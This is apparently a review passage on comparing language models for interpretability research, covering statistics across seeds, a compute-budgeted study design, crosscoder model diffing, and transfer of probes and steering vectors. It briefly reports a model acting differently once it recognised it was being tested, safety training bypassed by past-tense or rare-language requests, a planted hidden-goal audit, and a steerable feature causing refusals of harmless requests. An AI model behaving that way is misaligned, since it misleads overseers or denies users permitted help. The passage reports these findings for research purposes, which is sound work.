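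Trott's 36 Pythia models form 630 pairs. He ran a linear regression on the pairs and found that the correlation between two models' developmental curves was 0.05 higher when the models were the same size than when they were different sizes, with a standard error of 0.002. The effect may well be real, but an ordinary regression treats the pairs as independent even though many of them share a model, which would make that standard error too small.

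The test texts are a sample too. Sellam and colleagues propose the Multi-Bootstrap, which resamples both the models and the test examples with replacement, then recalculates the result. After 1,000 repetitions, the spread of the results estimates the uncertainty from both sources. They used it to compare two ways of reducing gender bias with text in which gendered pronouns were randomly swapped. Training on this text from the start gave a bias score 0.064 lower than adding it only at the end. The p-value was 0.132 when they resampled both models and examples, but 0.005 when they resampled only the models and 0.053 when they resampled only the examples. In a comparison of features, it would be best to resample whole documents rather than individual tokens, because neighbouring tokens aren't independent.

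Pairing can make a study more sensitive. When Sellam and colleagues continued training each BERT copy on the altered text, the average bias score fell from 0.423 to 0.261. The scores before and after overlapped, but comparing each copy with its own earlier version gave a p-value of 0.001. Models with different architectures can't start from the same weights, so researchers can pair them only by data order. A permutation test on paired models must swap labels only within each pair.

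### A worked design

Suppose a research group wants to study three architectures (standard attention, grouped-query attention and Mamba) and two objectives (next-token and multi-token prediction) at two sizes (160 and 410 million parameters). Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict the next several tokens at each position instead of only one. With five seeds for each of the 12 combinations, the group has to train 60 models, each on 10 billion tokens.

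A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, because each weight requires about two operations per token to make a prediction and about four to calculate how to adjust the weights.

| | 160M models | 410M models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operations for one run | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| Operations for 30 runs | 2.9 × 10²⁰ | 7.4 × 10²⁰ |

The total is about 1.0 × 10²¹ operations. A GPU that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would need roughly 700 hours. Small models often use a GPU less efficiently, so the actual time might be two or three times longer. Trying five learning rates for each combination, on a tenth of the text, would add about 70 hours.

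Training the dictionaries could take more compute than training the models. If the group trains autoencoders at three depths in each model, with three seeds at each depth because individual dictionaries are unstable, it will have 540 dictionaries. With 32 entries per dimension, as in Wang and colleagues' study, training them on a billion tokens each would add about 140 GPU-hours. Training them on 8 billion tokens each, as Paulo and Belrose did, would add more than 1,100.

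The whole study would therefore take between about 900 and 1,900 GPU-hours at the assumed speed. At three dollars an hour, it would cost less than 6,000 dollars. For comparison, Sellam and colleagues needed about 1,700 hours on Google's older TPU chips to train each of their 25 models.

The next table shows how precisely the group could estimate each effect on a property of a model, such as the share of its features that respond to grammar. The figures are in units of the standard deviation between seeds and assume that the runs are independent and equally variable.

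| Effect | Groups compared | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objective | 30 runs against 30 | 0.26 |
| Size | 30 runs against 30 | 0.26 |
| Architecture, two at a time | 20 runs against 20 | 0.32 |
| Whether the objective's effect depends on size | 4 groups of 15 | 0.52 |
| Whether the objective's effect depends on architecture | 4 groups of 10 | 0.63 |
| Whether that dependence itself changes with size | 8 groups of 5 | 1.26 |

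The fourth and later rows are interactions. For example, if multi-token training raises the share of grammar features by 10 points in transformers but only 2 points in Mamba, the interaction is 8 points. If the standard deviation between seeds is 5 points, the standard error of this interaction is about 3 points, and the group would probably detect it. The interaction in the last row has a standard error of more than 6 points, so the design could detect it only if it were very large.

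For similarity scores, the 60 models form 1,770 pairs. Of these, 120 differ only in seed and give the baseline. Apart from seed, another 300 differ only in architecture, 150 only in objective and 150 only in size. The remaining 1,050 differ in two or all three of these factors.

The group could commit to specific predictions beforehand. For example, in text from the machine that prints x, x, x, y over and over, the first and second x are both followed by another x, so telling them apart only helps a model predict two letters ahead. They should therefore be easier to tell apart in a multi-token model's last shared layer than in a next-token model's last layer. And if Venkatesh is right that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits, disabling the same number of query heads should do more damage in models that use it than in models with standard attention.

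Some mismatches would remain. If 12 heads share two sets of keys and values, a 160M-parameter transformer loses about 12 million parameters, or 7%. The group could widen other layers to compensate, but that would add a second difference between the models. Predicting an extra token means using the output vocabulary table again, which adds about a fifth to the compute of a 160M model and isn't included in the estimate above.

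The short training runs are a more serious limitation. With Pythia's batch size, training on ten billion tokens would end at about step 4,800, even though this is slightly more than the 8.2 billion tokens that van der Wal and colleagues give as compute-optimal for a 410M model. They found that linguistic information in the Pythia models settles only around step 10,000, and function vector heads appear around step 16,000. The design could therefore compare induction heads but would probably miss function vector heads. Training on 40 billion tokens would include both and increase the compute needed to train the models to about 2,900 GPU-hours.

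### What existing suites offer

Several public collections of models already provide parts of such a design:

| Suite | What varies | What stays fixed | Runs per condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia | Size, from 14M to 12B parameters | Objective, text and its order | 1 |
| PolyPythias | Seed, and size from 14M to 410M | Objective, source text and settings for each size | 10 |
| MultiBERTs | Seed | Architecture, size, objective and source text | 25 |
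| OLMo | Size and version; versions also differ in data and recipe | No single set of factors across versions | Usually 1 |
| Ettin | Objective together with direction of attention; six sizes | Text and, within each pair, layout and nearly all settings | 1 |

None of these model suites includes a state space model, and none varies the training objective while also training several seeds for each one. Ettin comes closest to a controlled test of the objective, but its models with different objectives also differ in the direction of attention. Its models of different sizes also differ in learning rate and weight decay.

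The suites are still useful for studying the factors they vary. PolyPythias and Pythia save 154 checkpoints per run and Ettin saves 236, so researchers can compare models during training as well as after it. PolyPythias can also provide a baseline for variation between seeds when a new model is trained on the same text. For instance, a group that trained five Mambas to match Pythia-160M would have ten transformers to compare them with.

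### Small models and frontier models

One objection is that models with 160 or 410 million parameters reveal little about frontier models, which are hundreds or thousands of times larger. *Position* itself warns that success at one scale offers limited guidance at the next. Studying only the smallest models would also give a misleading picture of late training. In PolyPythias, performance fell between roughly steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except 410M, and it fell most in the smallest models.

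Van der Wal and colleagues provide some evidence on the other side. They trained classifiers to read grammatical and semantic information from the models at each checkpoint, and the curves had average correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 across sizes. They also used patterns in the weights of smaller models to predict which 410M runs would fail. Patterns from the 31M, 70M and 160M models explained at least 96% of the variation in the final scores, while those from the 14M models explained only 18%. But eight of the ten runs had similar scores, so a method that only identified the two failed runs would explain most of the variation. The prediction also needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and none of this evidence covers models larger than 410M.

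The worked design can't close that gap, since two model sizes are too few to establish a trend. But it can test whether changing the attention mechanism alone alters which concepts small models learn. This test isn't practical with frontier models, because nobody will train one five times with each of three architectures. If the small models do learn different concepts, architecture can matter, and researchers know what to look for in larger models.

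The group could test whether its findings extend to larger models by training one 1.4-billion-parameter model for each combination of architecture and objective. On 10 billion tokens, these six runs would take about 350 GPU-hours. Before training began, the group would use the smaller models to predict each result. A single failed prediction could be due to chance, but if most of the six failed, the group would have good reason not to apply its findings to larger models.

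## What can comparisons across models do for interpretability?

Controlled comparisons can reveal why two models differ, but sometimes it's enough to know how they differ. A company that plans to replace one chatbot with another wants to know what the new model does differently, regardless of whether the cause is its architecture, data or post-training. Uncontrolled comparisons can help identify those differences. They can also help with reusing work from one model on another.

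### Finding what is new in a model

Behavioural tests mostly find problems that their designers thought to look for. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that turned out to be overly sycophantic. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that comparing its internal features with those of the earlier version might have revealed the problem before release. Researchers call such comparisons model diffing, after the tools that show programmers which lines of code have changed.

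Standard crosscoders aren't well suited to finding concepts that only one model has, because they favour shared entries. Suppose one free entry could represent either a concept that both models have, reducing each model's error by 5, or a concept that only model A has, reducing A's error by 8. The shared concept reduces the total error by 10, so the crosscoder learns that one.

Jiralerspong and Bricken's dedicated feature crosscoder divides the dictionary into one part for model A, one for model B and one for both:

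A ≈ z_A D_A + z_S D_SA

B ≈ z_B D_B + z_S D_SB

Here A and B are the two models' activations. The codes z_A and z_B belong to the reserved parts, z_S is the shared code, and each D is a decoder. An entry reserved for A does not affect the reconstruction of B, so training adjusts it only to reduce A's error. In the example, it would learn the concept that only A has, because 8 is more than 5.

However, a reserved entry can still learn a concept that both models have. If the shared concept reduced A's error by 9, the reserved entry might learn it instead, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that only A has it.

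Jiralerspong and Bricken measured both effects on artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts, about 51 of them exclusive to each model. They applied a random linear transformation and offset to the concept directions in one model to imitate the mismatch between real architectures. Their crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard one did, especially when the dictionary had fewer entries than there were concepts, which is probably the case for real models. It also generally produced more false positives. Some of these were shared concepts in the reserved parts, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken think the extra false positives are worth accepting in a safety audit, since later tests can rule out a false alarm but can't recover a feature that the crosscoder missed.

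### Political and copyright features

They then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, using 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers. In the part of the dictionary reserved for Qwen, they found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it produced something like propaganda when the researchers strengthened the feature and gave a more truthful answer when they weakened it. Narrower features covered Taiwan, Hong Kong and criticism of Chinese lending abroad. Llama's part contained a feature for American exceptionalism, which turned a balanced answer into an assertion of American superiority.

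They tested the two main features on 30 prompts each, with Claude Opus 4.1 rating the answers. Each feature strongly changed its own model's answers but had almost no effect on the other model's. When asked about other countries, the steered models still brought up the Chinese Communist Party or American superiority, so the features don't represent propaganda or national pride in general.

A second comparison paired OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. In GPT-OSS, the researchers found a feature that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Weakening it made the model try to reproduce copyrighted texts, but it mostly made them up, so the feature controls the refusal rather than access to the text. The copyright feature is their best evidence that model diffing can reveal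 something unexpected, because earlier research had led them to expect the political features but not this one. The DeepSeek model also had a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, but that isn't independent confirmation because the model is a version of Qwen3-8B.

Most of the features in the reserved parts didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The full dictionary has 131,072 entries, and even 5% of them is more than 6,500. The researchers therefore selected features whose automatic descriptions sounded concerning, then tested those by steering. This method could miss a harmful feature whose description sounded harmless.

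The results also depend on the crosscoder's seed. In three runs with the same settings, the broad Chinese Communist Party feature appeared every time, but the American exceptionalism feature and the narrower Chinese ones each appeared in only two. A standard crosscoder found just one of the political features, a less exclusive version of the broad one. So a crosscoder not finding a difference is only weak evidence that the models are alike. In preliminary experiments, the method also had trouble comparing a model with its fine-tuned version, which is the comparison a developer would need to check an update.

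To check whether a feature was exclusive to one model, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a linear map from that model's activations to the other's, used the map to transfer the feature, steered both models and had Claude compare the results. All the political and copyright features got the highest exclusivity score, which means that the map found no equivalent direction for them. The score doesn't show that Llama lacks the concept of alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and it doesn't show whether a feature came from deliberate training or from the data.

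### Moving probes and steering vectors

If two models share a concept, researchers may be able to reuse tools built for one model on the other. The two most common tools are probes, which detect a concept in a model's activations, and steering vectors, which researchers add to the activations to change the model's behaviour.

Suppose a linear map turns Llama's activations into approximations of Qwen's:

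h_Q ≈ M h_L + b

Adding a steering vector δ to Llama's activations changes the right-hand side by

M(h_L + δ) + b − (M h_L + b) = Mδ

so the equivalent vector for Qwen is Mδ. A probe works differently because it computes a score, w · h_L. To use it on Qwen, researchers need a map in the opposite direction, h_L ≈ N h_Q + c. Substituting this into the score gives

w · h_L ≈ (Nᵀw) · h_Q + constant

so the equivalent probe is Nᵀw.

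*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) uses small models to steer larger ones. Its formula for the transferred vector includes the offset b, although b cancels for a steering vector. Unless b is small, including it also pushes the larger model in a direction unrelated to the concept.

Interpretability tools have transferred well within a family of models in simple cases. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports that a probe trained on Pythia-70m was about as accurate on Pythia-160m as a probe trained on Pythia-160m itself. Steering vectors that change the language of a response also transferred between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Son and colleagues' suggestion about reusing tools between those two Gemma models needed this kind of test. However, sparse autoencoders didn't transfer without further training.

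Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared how well probes and steering vectors transfer between model families, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted the maps on neutral text, then transferred probes and steering vectors for truthfulness and sentiment from each model to each of the others, which gave twelve combinations of model pair and concept. For probes, they measured how often a text with the concept scores higher than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5, so if Qwen's own probe scores 0.96 and the transferred one 0.90, the transferred probe keeps 0.40/0.46, or 87%, of the performance above chance.

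By this measure, transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of their performance. Transferred steering vectors had 44 to 93% of the effect of the target model's own vector when both were scaled to disturb that model's predictions on neutral text equally. The probe kept a larger share than the steering vector in eleven of the twelve combinations.

The gap is less certain than these figures suggest. The probes had close to perfect scores, which makes their losses look small. On a scale that corrects for this, the probes did better in only nine combinations. The maps also fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than neutral text, so the maps may account for some of the lost steering effect. Nine of the twelve results were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance.

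Even within one model, the best direction for detecting a concept may not be the best for steering. Suppose true statements average 1 higher than false ones in each of two activations. Within each group, the activations vary independently, with variances of 1 and 100. The best probe divides each difference by its variance, which gives (1, 0.01), so it nearly ignores the second activation. But moving from the average representation of false statements to that of true ones requires adding (1, 1). The two directions have a cosine similarity of only 0.71. In Sadeghi and Becker's models, the best probe for truthfulness had 21 to 64% of the steering effect of the difference between averages. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference between averages.

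Researchers can't assume that an intervention will work on a second model just because a probe does. A failed intervention also doesn't prove that the second model lacks the concept. Transfer weakened some steering vectors by more than half, although all three models clearly represent truthfulness and sentiment. Imperfect transfer also makes Jiralerspong and Bricken's exclusivity score harder to interpret, because a poor map between models could make a shared feature look exclusive.

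Good controls can separate some of these possibilities. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) fits a rotation between two models on one set of concepts, then uses it to transfer steering vectors for concepts outside that set. It compares each transferred vector with the target model's own vector, a random direction and a vector from a rotation fitted to mismatched concepts. If the mismatched rotation worked equally well, successful steering wouldn't be evidence that the models share an arrangement of concepts. Transfer to state space models is a further question, and Barez and colleagues list transferability beyond transformers among the field's open problems.

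### Shared dictionaries

Researchers would save more work if they could label a whole dictionary once and use it on many models. Thasarathan and colleagues' universal dictionary comes close, but adding a model requires training another encoder and decoder.

Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, try to use the same directions for every model. They first apply a fixed random projection that gives all the models' activations the same number of dimensions. One encoder then produces a sparse code z for any model, and a learned gate g, with a value between 0 and 1 for each entry, splits the code:

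shared code = z ⊙ g

private code = z ⊙ (1 − g)

For example, if an entry is 2.0 and its gate g is 0.9, 1.8 goes to the dictionary shared by all the models and 0.2 goes to the model's private dictionary. Training penalises g(1 − g), which is largest at g = 0.5, to push each entry towards one dictionary or the other. It also favours similar shared codes across models for the same image.

Zhu and Luo tested this on a vision transformer, SigLIP and DINOv2, the same kinds of model that Thasarathan and colleagues used. The shared dictionary alone explained 54% of the variance in the activations, and adding the private ones raised this to 60%. The shared dictionary also explained about half the variance for CLIP, which wasn't used in training. But CLIP, like SigLIP, was trained to match images with captions, so a model with a less familiar objective would be a harder test.

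The models could still have many concepts of their own, even though the private dictionaries added only six percentage points. One term in the training error measures how well the shared dictionary reconstructs the activations on its own, so training puts as much as possible into that dictionary. The shared and private parts also leave 40% of the variance unexplained, and some of that could come from concepts specific to one model. The shared dictionary may be useful for labelling what several models have in common, but Jiralerspong and Bricken's approach is better suited to finding differences.

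### Choosing the level of description

Comparisons can also show how specific a claim about a model should be. *Position*, by Biderman and colleagues, gives the example of the claim that neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects. If a different neuron detects them in the next run, or at the next checkpoint, the claim holds only for one particular set of weights.

A finding about repeated sequences could take several forms:

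| Claim | Where it could hold |
| --- | --- |
| Head 5 of layer 4 copies the token that came next last time | One checkpoint |
| A head copies that token with the help of a head in an earlier layer | Transformers with at least two layers |
| The model stores each token with the one before it and looks it up later | Transformers and Mamba |

The broader claims deserve more trust as claims about language models, because researchers have tested them under more conditions. But they are less useful for changing a particular model. To disable the mechanism, an engineer needs to know which attention head to remove, and the broadest claim doesn't establish whether such a head exists. A practical finding would describe the general mechanism and give a procedure for locating its parts in a new model.

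A more general description of a finding doesn't always hold across runs. Li and colleagues' bracket models learned different rules, so no single statement about the algorithm is true of them all. The right claim there is a frequency, such as the share of models of a given design that learn to count brackets. A description can also become so general that it fits any successful network.

To avoid this, Biderman and colleagues recommend testing explanations on unfamiliar inputs. They cite a 2019 study of models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. The models did well on ordinary test data by relying on superficial sentence patterns, but failed on examples chosen to break those patterns. An explanation that identifies the real mechanism should predict such failures.

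### Predicting and designing training

Biderman and colleagues want the field to go further and explain why training produces a mechanism. They object to what they call "fix it in post", where developers train a model and then patch its flaws. When DALL-E 2, an early image generator, produced mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. The images became more varied, but the model's bias remained. Safety training of language models can be similarly superficial, since people have got around it by asking for harmful information in the past tense or in a less common language.

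They propose measuring progress by three abilities, in order of difficulty. The first is predicting a property of the finished model from its training setup. Developers can already do this for average prediction error, using formulas called scaling laws based on the model's size and the amount of compute. Predicting particular behaviours is harder. For example, researchers who tried to forecast which passages a large model will memorise concluded that their method wasn't good enough.

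Intervening on training means noticing that a run is going wrong and changing it before it ends. For example, a developer might remove private data before the model memorises it. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that models absorb text most readily about 10 to 20% of the way through training, so that may be a particularly bad time to include private data.

Designing training means choosing a property in advance and finding a procedure that reliably produces it. Suppose developers want the proportion of women in an image generator's pictures of each profession to match official employment statistics. Using training images with the same proportions isn't enough, and Biderman and colleagues say that no existing training method achieves this match.

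Comparisons provide the evidence for all three, because a single run can't show what would have happened under other conditions. Qin and colleagues' experiments with centre-embedded sentences are a small step towards design. They show developers how to make a model more likely to learn a particular grammar rule, though not how to guarantee it.

The three abilities don't prove understanding. Someone could predict a property by fitting a curve to earlier runs, or find a good training recipe by trying thousands. Biderman and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the abilities as necessary signs of a theory, not the theory itself. They make a stronger case for a research programme than for the promise of safer models. They blame the "fix it in post" approach for many recurring safety failures, but understanding why a failure arises doesn't guarantee that developers can prevent it without unacceptable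 drawbacks.

### The case for studying one model at a time

Someone responsible for the safety of a particular chatbot may not care whether its features are universal. Nanda and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why their team at Google DeepMind stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and now works on specific safety problems. Their main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The existing alignment tests found misaligned behaviour 0% of the time, because the model often recognised that it was being tested and behaved accordingly. When the auditors subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple vector.

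Nanda and colleagues recommend judging research by proxy tasks, measurable tasks that stand in for the real goal. They spent much of 2024 improving how well sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations, but say they learned more from testing whether autoencoders were useful. For example, they expected probes built on sparse features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. They still consider autoencoders good for discovering things nobody thought to look for, which is how Jiralerspong and Bricken use crosscoders.

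They are also wary of results from toy models and very small language models such as GPT-2 Small, because these may reflect quirks that don't generalise. That criticism applies to much of the research that compares models. But researchers can only identify a quirk by checking whether other models have it, so the criticism is also a reason to compare models.

Trott accepts that generalisation doesn't matter to someone who only wants to describe one model, but argues that most interpretability researchers want more, since they look for universal circuits. Even a strictly practical audit depends on some generalisation. Nanda and colleagues say that the lasting contribution of research on today's models is usually its methods rather than its findings about those models. Judging whether a method will work on the next model requires comparing models. Szablewski and colleagues found, for instance,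 that whether their detection methods worked on the same quirk depended on how the model had acquired it.

Proxy tasks can also help test model diffing. In an experiment that Nanda and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked others to find it. Researchers could similarly plant a known difference in one of two models and measure how often a team that hasn't been told about the difference finds it. This would be more informative than a crosscoder's reconstruction score.

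In a comment on the post, one reader objected to this strategy, arguing that researchers can't foresee how the most important discoveries will be used. The commenter asked readers to imagine Newton predicting the effects of mechanics before he had invented it. Nanda and colleagues agree that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and that part of the field should pursue it, but they expect too many researchers to choose it anyway because it appeals to them more.

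### Automated analysis and closed models

General findings might become unnecessary if software could map every circuit in a new model within a day, because nobody would need to guess which circuits it shares with an old one. Trott replies that researchers would then have descriptions of huge numbers of models and would need concepts for comparing them. He also thinks that being able to say what makes two models alike is itself a sign of progress. These arguments won't persuade someone who only wants a correct analysis of the latest model. A better reason for that person to value comparisons is that automated tools make mistakes. They can produce convincing labels for features of an untrained network, and researchers discover such errors by making comparisons with untrained models and repeated runs.

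Biderman and colleagues have a related worry about using AI systems to do the research itself. If the systems find better training recipes by a process that nobody understands, developers will get improved models but still won't know when those models will fail.

A harder problem is that outsiders can't examine the weights of most leading commercial models, and developers rarely release extra seeds or checkpoints. Trott replies that a question can be important even if it is hard to study, and that researchers can start with open collections such as Pythia and OLMo 2. This is reasonable, but outsiders still wouldn't know whether a result from Pythia applies to a closed model.

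Developers are in a better position than outsiders, who lack access to the weights. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic used model diffing on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to follow how the model's awareness of being tested emerged during training. Outsiders could still publish a prediction based on open models, such as the point in training at which a circuit should form, and ask the developer to check it and report the result.
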